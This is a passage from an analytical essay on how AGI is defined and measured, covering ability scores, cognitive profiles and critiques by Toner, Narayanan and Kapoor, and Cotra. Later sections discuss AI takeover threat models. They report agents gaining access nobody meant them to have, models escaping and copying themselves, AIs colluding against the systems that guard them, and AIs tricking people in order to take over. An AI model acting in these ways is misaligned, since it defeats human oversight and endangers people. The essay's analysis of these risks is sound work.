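|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 60 | 60 |
| p = 0.5 | 60 | 36 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 60 | 0 |
| Fourati's combined score | 60 | about 16 |

GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24% on Fourati's combined score. He starts from an ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5, one percentage point above the figure in the table of abilities. He notes that 24% is much closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles on which versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the test's makers could have raised or lowered those scores by choosing easier or harder puzzles.

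The strict versions are also very sensitive to small choices. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its geometric mean 0, but Fourati reports 16 because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If he had used 1 out of 100, the result would have been about 39. The score also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. GPT-5 gets 70% for on-the-spot reasoning with an ordinary average of that ability's parts, but 19% or 5% with geometric means, depending on the weights, because it failed the test of working out a sorting rule.

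Treating every ability as essential has a more basic problem. A brilliant mathematician who is completely deaf might score 0 for auditory processing, and the geometric mean would give her a general intelligence of 0. Even the ordinary average would give her at most 90%, so she would fall short of the standard for AGI. A missing ability limits a mind only in tasks that need it, and the ten abilities probably differ a lot in how many tasks need them.

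No formula that treats all ten abilities alike can show which are missing. A firm that wants to check proofs might prefer B to A if B scores zero in areas like hearing, but it would want to know if one of those areas was memory. Fourati agrees that no single number captures general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their own total "could be misleading", since a system could score 90% and still be unable to form new memories. They recommend publishing the full profile along with the total.

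### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind's more recent proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides the mind into ten "faculties" and gives no total score. Morris and Legg are among its authors. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

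Language models would probably look less capable by this list than by the one in *A Definition of AGI*. This list counts general knowledge as only a part of memory, whereas the earlier paper gives it 10% of the total score. It also makes social cognition a whole faculty, whereas the earlier paper gives just 2% to the ability to work out what other people know and believe.

To build a profile, evaluators would first give a system many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that it couldn't have seen in training. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. The profile shows what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty, and how uncertain each figure is. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the median on even one faculty to struggle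 with some real work. They would want further checks even on a system that reached the 99th percentile on all ten.

The percentiles don't mean the same thing as those in *Levels of AGI*. Most adults can't program, so a system would need very little skill to beat the median adult at programming, but much more to beat the median skilled programmer. A claim that a system is "at the 50th percentile" is therefore incomplete without a description of the people it was compared with.

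The profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues think existing tests are too weak to produce reliable profiles and have large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They are working with academics on new tests.

### Whether human tests work on machines

A test that works well on people may not measure the same thing in a machine. Psychologists trust a short reasoning test because people who do well on it tend to do well on many other problems, but that may not be true of a language model. Failing a test can also mean something different for a machine. A child who can't fill in the missing letter in "do_r" probably has trouble reading. GPT-4 got full marks for writing but none for this kind of task, because it took in text as chunks of several letters and had difficulty with the letters inside them.

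*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* complains more broadly that psychologists haven't agreed on what intelligence is, so AI researchers who claim to measure it may not be measuring anything well defined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) is more favourable to the ten-ability score, because the underlying theory belongs to psychology and the score's users can't alter it to suit themselves. But they still have to decide how to adapt the tests, what memory a system may use and how to combine the results. The definition also doesn't specify whether a system that only responds to prompts could qualify. Such a system might score 100% without ever acting on its own initiative, which would fail OpenAI's requirement that AGI be "highly autonomous".

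Hendrycks and colleagues try to make such errors less likely by testing many narrow abilities separately, so that a strength in one is less likely to hide a weakness in another. They advise evaluators to reword questions in case a model has memorised the answers. Their definition also specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can run the tests and dispute a grade.

Burnell and colleagues reply that they care about what a system can accomplish, not whether it works like a brain. They would test each faculty with several kinds of task, so that an odd format affects the result less. They expect some parts of human thinking to be irrelevant to machines, and note that machines already have abilities people lack, such as sensing their surroundings with lasers. They say that nobody has yet shown how scores on the ten faculties relate to practical work, and that a developer still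 has to test a system on the actual job.

Tools make it harder to compare machines with people. A reader of Todd's article pointed out that a mathematician with pencil and paper is far more capable than one without, and even more capable with mathematical software. Burnell and colleagues would give people and machines the same tools, but that doesn't settle which tools to allow. If a system can search the internet during a history test, for example, the result no longer measures its memory.

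These replies are more convincing when a system fails a test than when it passes. If a system can't do something that most people can, it doesn't match human generality, whatever the reason. But a person's success on a test tells us a good deal about how they will do on other tasks, and we can't yet make the same inference about a machine. A profile of high scores is good evidence of how a machine will do on the tasks tested, but much weaker evidence about anything else.

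### Whether a profile needs the word "AGI"

Someone who has a system's full profile often doesn't need the word "AGI". An engineer who sees a zero for memory knows what to work on, and she learns nothing more from hearing the system called "57% of an AGI". People can often discuss particular dangers without the word too. *A Definition of AGI* separately defines "pandemic AI", which could engineer new pathogens, and "cyberwarfare AI", which could attack power grids or banks, and says that both could arrive before AGI.

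The idea of AGI helps explain what is on the list, because without the aim of matching a human mind, there would be little reason to test history, hearing and calculus together or to treat a gap in any of them as a shortfall. But "human-level cognition" would explain the list just as well, so this is a better reason to keep the comparison with people than to keep the term "AGI".

Measuring AGI by degrees also tends to bring back the question of whether a system is an AGI or not. *A Definition of AGI* scores systems by percentage but counts only a system with 100% as an AGI. Morris and colleagues reject a single endpoint, yet they say that the level they call competent AGI best matches most earlier ideas of AGI and "may precipitate rapid societal change once achieved". A scale can show how far a system is from such a point, but showing that the point matters takes a separate argument about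 what happens to work, research or security when a system reaches it.

Agreeing on a scale wouldn't end disagreements about the future either. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, using the same data and definition, often still reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Some critics think better definitions can't fix the term, because they object to making AGI the goal. Morris herself titled an essay *Please Stop Talking About AGI* two years after proposing the levels.

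## The case that AGI is a misleading frame

Better scales don't help much if the idea of AGI is itself the problem. People who think it is tend to conflate three arguments: that listeners can no longer tell what a speaker means by the word, that AGI is a bad goal for AI research, and that nothing important would change on the day a system met even a perfect definition. An agreed definition would fix the first problem, but it wouldn't make AGI a better goal or its arrival more important. Someone could also accept the second argument and reject the third, if they think AGI is a terrible goal because they expect it to change everything.

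### A word that worked better from a distance

Toner pictures AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, and today's best systems are inside it. They are past some people's definitions and well short of others', so one person may now use "AGI" to mean systems that already exist while another means systems that are far more capable. She doesn't object to vagueness itself, since people manage well enough with vague words like "love" and "justice."

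The choice of definition matters because AI has progressed unevenly. If AI had advanced smoothly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time, and nobody would have needed to ask which one a speaker meant. With uneven progress, a system might outperform people at most paid work, which would satisfy OpenAI's charter, years before it could learn a new skill as efficiently as a person does, which Chollet's definition requires.

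Toner thinks many people were wrong to assume that they would know AGI when they saw it, because serious people announced its arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others said it was still at least a decade away.

Some of this disagreement is about what AI can do, though. When the writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's definition, Cotra used the same definition and disagreed. She pointed out in Planned Obsolescence that the model couldn't run a vending machine at a profit, and that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job. "Most economically valuable work" is a loose phrase, but sharing it allowed them to argue about the model's abilities and not just vocabulary. Speakers can avoid much of the confusion that Toner describes by saying which definition they mean.

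One of Toner's readers blamed people more than the word. This reader remembered AGI having a fairly standard meaning a decade ago (a system at least as good as the average human at everything humans do) and thought people had since changed it because it suited them to claim that AGI was here. AI companies have reasons to do this, since their leaders have promised AGI within a few years and some of the companies' value may rest on those promises. But if self-interest made the term vague, it will do the same to any replacement once people can benefit from claiming to have achieved it.

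This is a problem for "superintelligence", which Toner still accepts as a name for AI far beyond what we have, because current systems are nowhere near it and the word still points in a clear direction. She adds that it is far away as an idea, and that nobody knows how far away it is in time. By her reasoning, the word will be useful only until systems get closer to it. It roughly means AI that is far smarter than humans in "most or all ways", and because progress is jagged, AI could reach "most" many years before "all". The reader who blamed self-interest already sees misleading definitions of superintelligence appearing. There are signs that experts are blurring the term too. In 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by six researchers and forecasters, used "strong AGI" for a technology more important than any before it, and noted that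 elsewhere people call this "superintelligence" or just "AGI".

Narrower terms can become vague too. "Recursive self-improvement" means that AI systems help to build their own successors. When OpenAI published two pieces about it on one day, Willison (2026) remarked, "I think it's their new AGI." A company that claims to have achieved recursive self-improvement might have a program that tries thousands of small changes to a model and keeps the ones that work, which engineers have been able to do for years. Or it might have a machine that can replace every AI researcher in the world.

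The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan drew this contrast in a keynote to a large machine-learning conference, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He compared AI researchers to explorers sailing to Hawaii, who can use one name for all the islands when they set out but need a name for each island when they are about to land. Replacing "AGI" with "superintelligence" substitutes another broad term, for something further off. Toner's other suggestion, to name the particular development one expects to matter, comes closer to providing the specific terms that researchers need.

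### AGI as a goal for research

Researchers could agree on exactly what AGI means and still be wrong to aim for it. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors describe six "traps" that make it harder for a field to choose good goals. They think talk of AGI makes all six worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | A shared word hides disagreement about goals | Journalists repeat claims about AGI without asking what the speaker means by it |
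| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts produce claims that no experiment could refute | Researchers presented a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | People treat a choice between values as a technical matter | Definitions of "universal intelligence" leave out the values behind them |
| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives decide which goal wins | Researchers chase top benchmark scores for money and reputation, although the scores are a poor guide to real use |
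| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off hard decisions | Engineers can't easily test a "universal algorithm" under standard operating conditions |
| Normalized exclusion | People affected by the technology have no say in its goals | OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profits |

Three of these traps (the illusion of consensus, bad science and generality debt) affect how well people think about what AI can do. For example, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that machine-learning researchers mean by "generality", including the number of tasks a system can do, whether it can be trained for any task, and how well it handles data unlike its training data. A new model can be more general in one of these senses and less so in another, so a forecaster may not learn much from the statement that AI is "becoming more general".

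The goal lottery and normalized exclusion concern who sets the field's goals, and why. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recall that AI companies once committed heavily to expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, while the field neglected deep learning for decades for what turned out to be bad reasons. They worry that a field with one grand goal will repeat the mistake. They also note that even top universities have only a fraction of companies' computing power, which gives companies most of the say over what AI research is for.

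Presuming that intelligence can be defined without value judgments matters for both measurement and the choice of goals. A list of the abilities that count as intelligence affects what people measure, and it also reflects someone's decision about which abilities are worth having.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations. Researchers should state their goals in highly specific language. The field should pursue many goals by many routes, and could spread its computing power more evenly among them. The people who choose the goals should include users, experts from other disciplines, the workers who label data, and anyone else the results affect.

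They also answer the view that AGI is a fine goal and just needs a better definition. They credit Morris and colleagues with bringing disagreements about AGI into the open, and admit they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. But they think people want AGI as a goal mainly because it offers the field a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think no definition can remove the hopes and fears attached to the words "intelligence" and "general", and that people use those hopes and fears to ask for more money and power. If the field must have one overall goal, they would choose "supporting and benefiting human beings".

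That goal is at least as vague as AGI. A company that automates a million jobs and a union that fights it can both claim to benefit human beings, so the goal could easily create its own illusion of consensus. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues hope democratic debate about the common good could settle such disputes, but people could also debate the meaning of AGI democratically.

It is also unclear how much of the trouble comes from talk of AGI. Benchmark-chasing and results that nobody can replicate are common throughout machine learning, and most of these problems might remain if the field dropped the term. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that talk of AGI makes the problems worse. They support the claim with examples and reasoning, but don't try to measure the effect.

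A more important reply, for anyone trying to foresee the future of AI, is that a bad goal can still be a likely outcome. Health officials prepare for pandemics even though nobody should want one. The largest AI companies are trying to build AGI whether or not other researchers approve, so it makes sense to ask what would happen if they succeeded. The six traps are good reasons to fund other kinds of research and to read claims about AGI carefully, but they don't show that AGI would be unimportant.

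### A milestone that nobody would notice

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor do think that AGI would be unimportant, at least as an event. They made the case in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in May 2025, when people were arguing over whether o3 was AGI. If AGI is such a momentous milestone, they asked, shouldn't it be obvious when somebody has built it? They thought the usual sceptical response, that nobody could tell because nobody agreed on a definition, missed this point.

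Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb made sense as a milestone for the Manhattan Project because an explosion left no doubt about whether the scientists had succeeded, and because the bomb had an immediate effect on the war and then on world politics. They expect that nobody will be able to say when AGI has arrived, and that not much will happen straight away.

To show why, they imagine a future system with the same design as o3 but far more competent. It can find any fact that is online and download and run any program. Language models are mediocre chess players at best, but this system could beat everybody by downloading a chess engine. It would outperform people at a great many tasks and would arguably be AGI. But it couldn't learn from experience. If one user taught it to work with a new software library, the next user would have to teach it all over again,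 because the lesson wouldn't change the model. It would probably also fail badly at many real jobs, so calling it "AGI" wouldn't help a business decide whether to buy it.

Togelius also objects that the term "AGI" suggests a single event after which different rules apply. He thinks the evidence for such an event is weak, and that anyone who believes in it should argue for it openly instead of letting the term imply it.

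But a change can be enormous without having a date. Milan published a letter from Andrew Conner, who imagines people in the 19th century waiting for an "artificial general machine". Machines soon became far better than people at digging and bending metal. They became about as good at washing dishes, and they still struggle to sew clothes. It would be meaningless to ask when machines overtook people at mechanical tasks in general, yet mechanisation changed almost everything about how people lived. Conner still thinks it is meaningful to talk about and plan for AI that is better than nearly all humans at nearly all tasks, even if nobody notices when that happens. Since this is very close to a definition of AGI, his analogy is a good argument against trying to date AGI, but not against thinking about it.

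### The trouble with each kind of definition

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that every definition of AGI based on a system's impact, internals or behaviour is either too strict or too weak to mark the point at which AI changes the world.

An impact definition, such as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, describes something that would certainly matter, but it depends on the state of the world as well as the AI system. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. They shouldn't, so it can't do the researcher's job however clever it is. Nobody can test for this kind of AGI in a laboratory, and we would see that AI qualifies only after it had spread widely, when we would no longer need a forecast.

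Togelius adds that the list of valuable work keeps changing. Monks once copied books by hand, and people later made a living from typesetting. Machines now do both, so if AGI means doing most of the valuable work of a given period, we have already reached it several times. One could fix the list at the tasks that were valuable in January 2025, but Togelius finds it odd for such a famous concept to mean something different each year. If the list includes every task that will ever become valuable, we would have to wait decades to find out whether a system qualified as AGI.

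He dismisses the fixed list too quickly. Statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods that they update from time to time, and the measure is useful even though people's shopping changes. A list of the work people did in 2025 could likewise show how much of that work machines had taken over, as long as nobody mistook this for the share of people left without work.

Under internals definitions, a system is AGI if it understands, reasons and learns as people do. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they test behaviour, and engineers keep building systems that pass the tests but lack those qualities. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to transform society long before it resembles a human mind in every way, so a definition that required full resemblance would be met too late, after the transformation.

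Most definitions of AGI are about behaviour, which in practice means benchmark scores. Narayanan and Kapoor object that developers can build systems to beat a benchmark without making them useful. Their example is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that defines human-machine parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

Later evidence supports this objection. If any benchmark could have predicted mass automation, it was OpenAI's GDPval, which hundreds of experts helped to write and which consists of realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after the benchmark's release, and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better still, yet AI's economic effects remained muted.

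Still, an imperfect test can be useful. A doctor can act on a blood test that is sometimes wrong if she knows roughly how often. Narayanan and Kapoor show that no benchmark score guarantees an economic transformation. To show that scores can't help predict one, they would need evidence that the two are hardly related. A few years of small economic effects can't establish that, because larger effects may come later.

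### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects to come late because diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, is slow. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread through the economy. Even in the industrial revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and it was remarkable for how long it continued.

Narayanan's keynote describes how this happened with electricity. Early factories had one large steam engine, which drove all the machines through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners tried replacing the steam boiler with an electric generator, with disappointing results. The real advantage of electricity was that it could supply power anywhere in the factory, and to use that advantage, owners had to rearrange the building around an assembly line. That took 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers.

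Narayanan expects AI to go through four stages: models improve, companies build products from them, early users experiment with the products, and finally organisations rearrange their work. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software engineering. An AI lab can speed up the first stage but has little control over the last.

If this is right, much current policy is based on a mistake. Many people in Washington speak of a race with China to AGI and believe the winner will dominate the world. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind American ones. They thought such a lead mattered little, because hundreds of thousands of people know how to build these models and secrets don't last. They expected the outcome to depend on which country put AI to better use over the following decades. In their view, America's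 real advantage was its wider use of digital tools and cloud computing and its better-trained workforce.

But the argument has a gap. Factories needed 40 years because people had to work out new arrangements and carry them out. A dynamo couldn't help with that, but an AI that can do whatever people can do might redesign the factory itself. Narayanan and Kapoor largely concede this in a joint statement in Asterisk. They wrote it with Nicholas Carlini, who brought the two sides together, and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. All six agree that if companies developed and deployed such a system within a decade, the results would not be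 normal at all.

In May, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that a company's announcement of AGI would have no practical consequences, whatever definition it used. But the joint statement includes a definition under which the consequences would be very large. They reconcile the two by arguing that nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, since it would have to learn from long contact with the real world, which limits the speed of progress. That may be true, but slower progress wouldn't make strong AGI unimportant.

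Both sides agree that when AI automates part of a job, people move to the parts that remain, and those bottlenecks limit how fast everything else can go. This predicts slow change while any essential step needs a human, and rapid change once none does. The second prediction is the labour argument that Todd and others make for treating AGI as a threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the last bottlenecks lie outside the AI itself. A new medical treatment often needs trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, and greater intelligence doesn't make patients respond sooner. This reply is strong for medicine but weaker for work done entirely on computers.

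The apparent speed of AI progress also depends on which effects one looks at. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Narayanan published in April 2025, Cotra pointed out that the date when AI replaces the last worker depends on the most cautious hospitals and law firms, while the date of the first disaster depends on the least cautious user. Regulations and customers' preferences slow helpful uses of AI but do little to restrain someone who wants to do harm.

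### Capability and power

People who accept that AGI would change the economy slowly might still fear it as the point at which humans lose control. Narayanan and Kapoor think this fear confuses capability, which is what a system can do when given a task, with power, which is what its surroundings let it affect. A system that could design a bridge has no power over bridges if its only connection to the world is a screen that an engineer reads.

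Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the confusion between capability and power with a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The description lists capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels, but it also says that the system can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, which are powers that somebody has to grant. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep refusing to grant them however capable AI becomes, so no level of capability makes control impossible. They expect companies to have good business reasons to supervise the AI they use, and they want regulation to strengthen those reasons where necessary.

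The distinction is useful because it shows that a capability score alone can't measure danger. Whether it removes the threshold depends on two further assumptions.

One is that people will be free to refuse. Cotra suggested in her debate with Narayanan that competition might take this freedom away. If every rival company follows its AI's strategy and does better as a result, a chief executive who insists on making her own decisions will go out of business, and the executives who survive will be in charge only in name. Narayanan answered that we are "definitely headed for that world", though he expected it to take decades and wasn't sure that it was a safety risk. He compared it to companies' dependence on the internet today. But the internet doesn't choose a company's strategy. If firms must defer to AI only once it passes some level of ability, that level matters a great deal, even though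 its effects come through human choices.

In the keynote a year later, he took a darker view of a similar future. He said that a world in which AI systems own and run companies, and hire and fire people, would already be dystopian, even if the systems had good aims. He wants laws and political effort to prevent it. This fits his view that power is a matter of choice, but it also implies that the choice will be hard and will get harder as AI improves.

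The other assumption is that a system has only the power people give it. People who work with computers often gain access that nobody meant them to have, and several AI companies reported in 2026 that their agents had done the same. Narayanan had allowed for this in the debate, saying we should assume every model can escape and copy itself, so that safety never depends on its being unable to. He would rather build up defences gradually while models are weak. Cotra doubts that this will be enough if very capable systems cooperate against the people using some of them to guard the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability doesn't automatically bring power, but some capabilities, such as hacking and persuasion, are ways of getting it.

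### Self-improvement as the exception

Narayanan and Kapoor make one large exception to their argument, for self-improving AI. They think AI systems that help with AI research will run into limits, such as the cost of computing, the slow collection of real-world data, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas, but they admit they could be wrong. If AI could improve itself without limit, some of its effects might be sudden, even if most of the economy still changed slowly. They want governments to have early warning of this, and the joint statement records their later remark that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement.

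They add that definitions of AGI don't capture it, since AGI could arrive long before it or long after. Someone watching only for AGI could therefore miss the development that even Narayanan and Kapoor consider most likely to upset their predictions.

In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan extends this point by distinguishing four kinds of progress: self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He says that none of them implies any of the others, whereas many people in AI expect self-improvement to lead to AGI and then quickly to superintelligence. He separates the first two because AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can check. A system might make its successors faster and cheaper, since speed and cost are easy to measure, but not more creative, since nobody has a good test of creativity.

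This argument works well against the modest kind of self-improvement, in which a program tests many small changes, but it is less convincing against the extreme kind. A machine that could replace all the world's AI researchers would need whatever creativity those researchers have, so it would already be humanlike in an important respect. Narayanan may be right that none of the four guarantees the others, but may still underestimate how much more likely one could make the next.

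He also accepts that AGI is already here in one sense. He thinks today's models, without further improvement, are good enough to transform the economy over a couple of decades, once people have dealt with problems such as reliability, regulation and connecting the models to existing systems. If so, we may already have passed the most important threshold for the economy, though nobody can say when.

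### What adoption shows so far

The evidence from ordinary workplaces mostly favours slow diffusion. In his keynote, Narayanan reported tests of models released by three leading companies over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. The difference matters a great deal to employers. If an agent that scores 70% does the same seven tasks out of ten correctly every time, a firm can hand over those seven. If it has a 30% chance of failing at any task on any day, someone has to check everything. Narayanan says that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases.

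Employment has also held up in some jobs that people expected AI to eliminate. The number of radiologists has grown since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted about a decade ago that they would be nearly extinct within five years. AI could translate almost as well as human translators nearly ten years ago, yet the number of translators has stayed roughly stable. Narayanan examined cases where companies blamed layoffs on AI and found that every company was under financial pressure and had another reason to cut staff.

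These examples show that AI can be good at a job's main task without eliminating the job. They are weaker evidence about AI that could do all of a job's tasks, because radiologists and translators kept their jobs partly by doing what the software couldn't. Cotra also suspects that the reliability problem might disappear suddenly, because she thinks it comes from one or two missing abilities, such as noticing one's own mistakes. Narayanan agrees that the improvement doesn't logically have to be slow.

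Sales of AI give some evidence on the other side. When Cotra scored her forecasts for 2025 in Planned Obsolescence, she found she had somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenues. Customers don't usually keep paying for a product they aren't using, so people were probably adopting AI faster than she had expected.

This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages, in which early adoption comes well before work is rearranged. In software engineering, Narayanan estimates that writing and fixing code was only about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, delivering it and taking responsibility for it. Even if AI did the coding instantly, the other two-thirds would remain, and a project would finish only 1.5 times as fast. He believes the remaining parts are growing as the coding shrinks.

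This could make the theory very hard to refute. If rapid sales count only as early adoption, and the stage that matters takes decades, no evidence from 2026 could show that diffusion is fast. Narayanan told Cotra in April 2025 that his view was testable even though it didn't reduce to a single yes-or-no question. Later in the debate, she asked whether he would think differently if, in 2025 or 2026, a general-purpose assistant worked well enough out of the box for people to let it send their emails and book their flights. He said this would be a big shift and would significantly change his evaluation. In a joint statement later that year, he and the *AI 2027* team all said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

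*AI is not normal technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but considers this beside the point. It argues that AI might do more than any earlier technology to change what it means to be human. Employment figures can't settle whether it will, since AI could change how people learn, write or keep company without putting many of them out of work.

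### AI companies as their own first customers

Figures for the whole economy also can't show whether AI is about to speed up its own development. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles will delay widespread adoption in the AI industry by more than "a couple years" once AI has the necessary abilities. AI companies like new technology, few rules stop them from using it internally, and they are already trying to automate their own research. If their suppliers are slow to adopt AI, they can start making the parts themselves.

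Changes in programming at these companies support her view. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their own code and documents until 2023. They then used chatbots to produce short pieces of code, which they copied into their files, and from 2025 they had agents that could write and edit whole files. By this account, Anthropic changed how it programs twice between 2023 and 2025, whereas factories took 40 years to adapt to electricity. Willison writes that agents took off at OpenAI in 2026 as well. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), describes AI as an increasingly integral part of research at the leading companies.

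But this evidence is about software, and Cotra's claim covers the whole industry, including chip factories and the power stations that supply them. Chip factories can't change as quickly as software. Evidence that agents write code also doesn't show who decides what the code is for. If researchers still choose the experiments and judge the results, Anthropic may have automated only Narayanan's middle third of the job.

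In their debate, Cotra asked Narayanan about a more demanding test, whether outsiders who could see inside the AI companies would find staff deferring to AI across many kinds of work, letting it lead teams, approve purchases and move large sums of money. He replied that such a finding would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. Yet he predicted that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual no matter what happened inside the companies. If the test came out against him, he would presumably have to give up some of that prediction.

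The test matters because Cotra's worst case looks like slow diffusion from the outside. She worries that companies will put most of their effort into using AI for research and make only enough products to keep their investors happy. Everyone else would see modest changes for years, then very large ones when the companies began using far more capable systems for other work. Muted economic effects in 2026 are therefore equally consistent with her worst case and Narayanan's optimism. Narayanan thinks Cotra's scenario is unlikely because he believes AI has to learn much of what it needs from real use, but he supports making companies disclose how they use AI internally so that outsiders can check.

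## The case for replacing AGI with specific milestones

Cotra expects much bigger changes from AI than Narayanan does, but she also tries to avoid the term "AGI". In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she described a panel she sat on with several venture capitalists and technologists at DealBook, a New York business event. The moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do, and about seven of the ten panellists thought it would probably arrive by 2030. He later asked whether AI would create or destroy more jobs over the next ten years, and eight of the ten said it would create more, so at least five must have given both answers.

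When Cotra pressed some of them, they retreated to a much milder meaning and said that we more or less have AGI already. She thinks this milder meaning misleads people about what may be coming. They hear that AGI is here or nearly here, see that little has changed, and conclude that it isn't a big deal. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers. People who expect changes this large have good reason to name the event they have in mind and explain why it would matter.

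### Transformative AI, an earlier replacement

People have tried to replace the term "AGI" before. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used "transformative AI" for AI whose effects would be at least as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that wanted to fund work on AI with very large effects, whether or not the AI resembled a human mind.

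Like "AGI", "transformative AI" was soon misunderstood and used inconsistently. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution". *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* found that some writers used the term for changes like those that followed electricity, while others reserved it for changes on the scale of the industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. Todd likes the term but says it never caught on.

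"Transformative AI" describes how big the change will be but not what will cause it, so someone watching for it wouldn't know what to look for until the change was well under way. A vague name for the cause doesn't help much either. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the term more precisely before estimating the prediction's probability at about 6%.

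### Toner's four milestones

Toner asks anyone who predicts a phase change to say which development will trigger it and why. She gives four examples.

| Milestone | Consequence Toner attaches to it | What one could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | Could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster | Whether a shortage of computing power would slow it down |
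| AI as adaptable as humans | Could lead to massive job loss that never reverses | Whether customers and laws would keep people in many jobs |
| Self-sufficient AI | Would no longer need humans and could dispense with them | Whether it would have any reason to |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status | Should radically change how people treat AI | How anyone could tell |

Each row contains two claims, that something will happen and that it will have a certain effect, and people can argue about them separately. An economist might accept that AI will become as adaptable as people and still doubt that the job losses would be permanent. When people talk about "AGI", they tend to merge the two claims, as happened on Cotra's panel. The rows also matter to different people. Whether AI is conscious is of little concern to a labour ministry, and a system could deserve moral consideration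 without being very capable.

Some of these milestones are still vague. "As adaptable as humans" raises the same questions as AGI about which humans and which tasks. Toner also suggests talking about vivid outcomes, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. She prefers these to economic statistics because some people who have studied the subject think a huge transformation might not show up in the statistics. Naming such an outcome makes clear how much change a speaker expects, but the outcome itself would come too late to serve as a warning.

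### Self-sufficient AI

The third milestone in the table comes from *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026). A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, using the chips, power stations, robots and factories it already has.

Cotra describes how much this would involve. Robots would have to maintain the power supply and replace equipment as it wore out. The AIs could make room for more copies by writing more efficient code, but eventually they would need more hardware. They would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings and power sources for them. When materials ran short they would have to invent substitutes, and they might also have to prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Today's systems clearly can't do all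 this.

Cotra chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. Like the people who define AGI by self-sufficiency, she reasons that AIs that still needed human workers couldn't kill everyone and survive. But she doesn't think this dependence guarantees safety, because AIs might trick or force people into building what they needed, or might control the world while people still did essential physical work. The milestone also suggests what to watch for before AI reaches it, since a system trying to take over would try to reduce its dependence on people.

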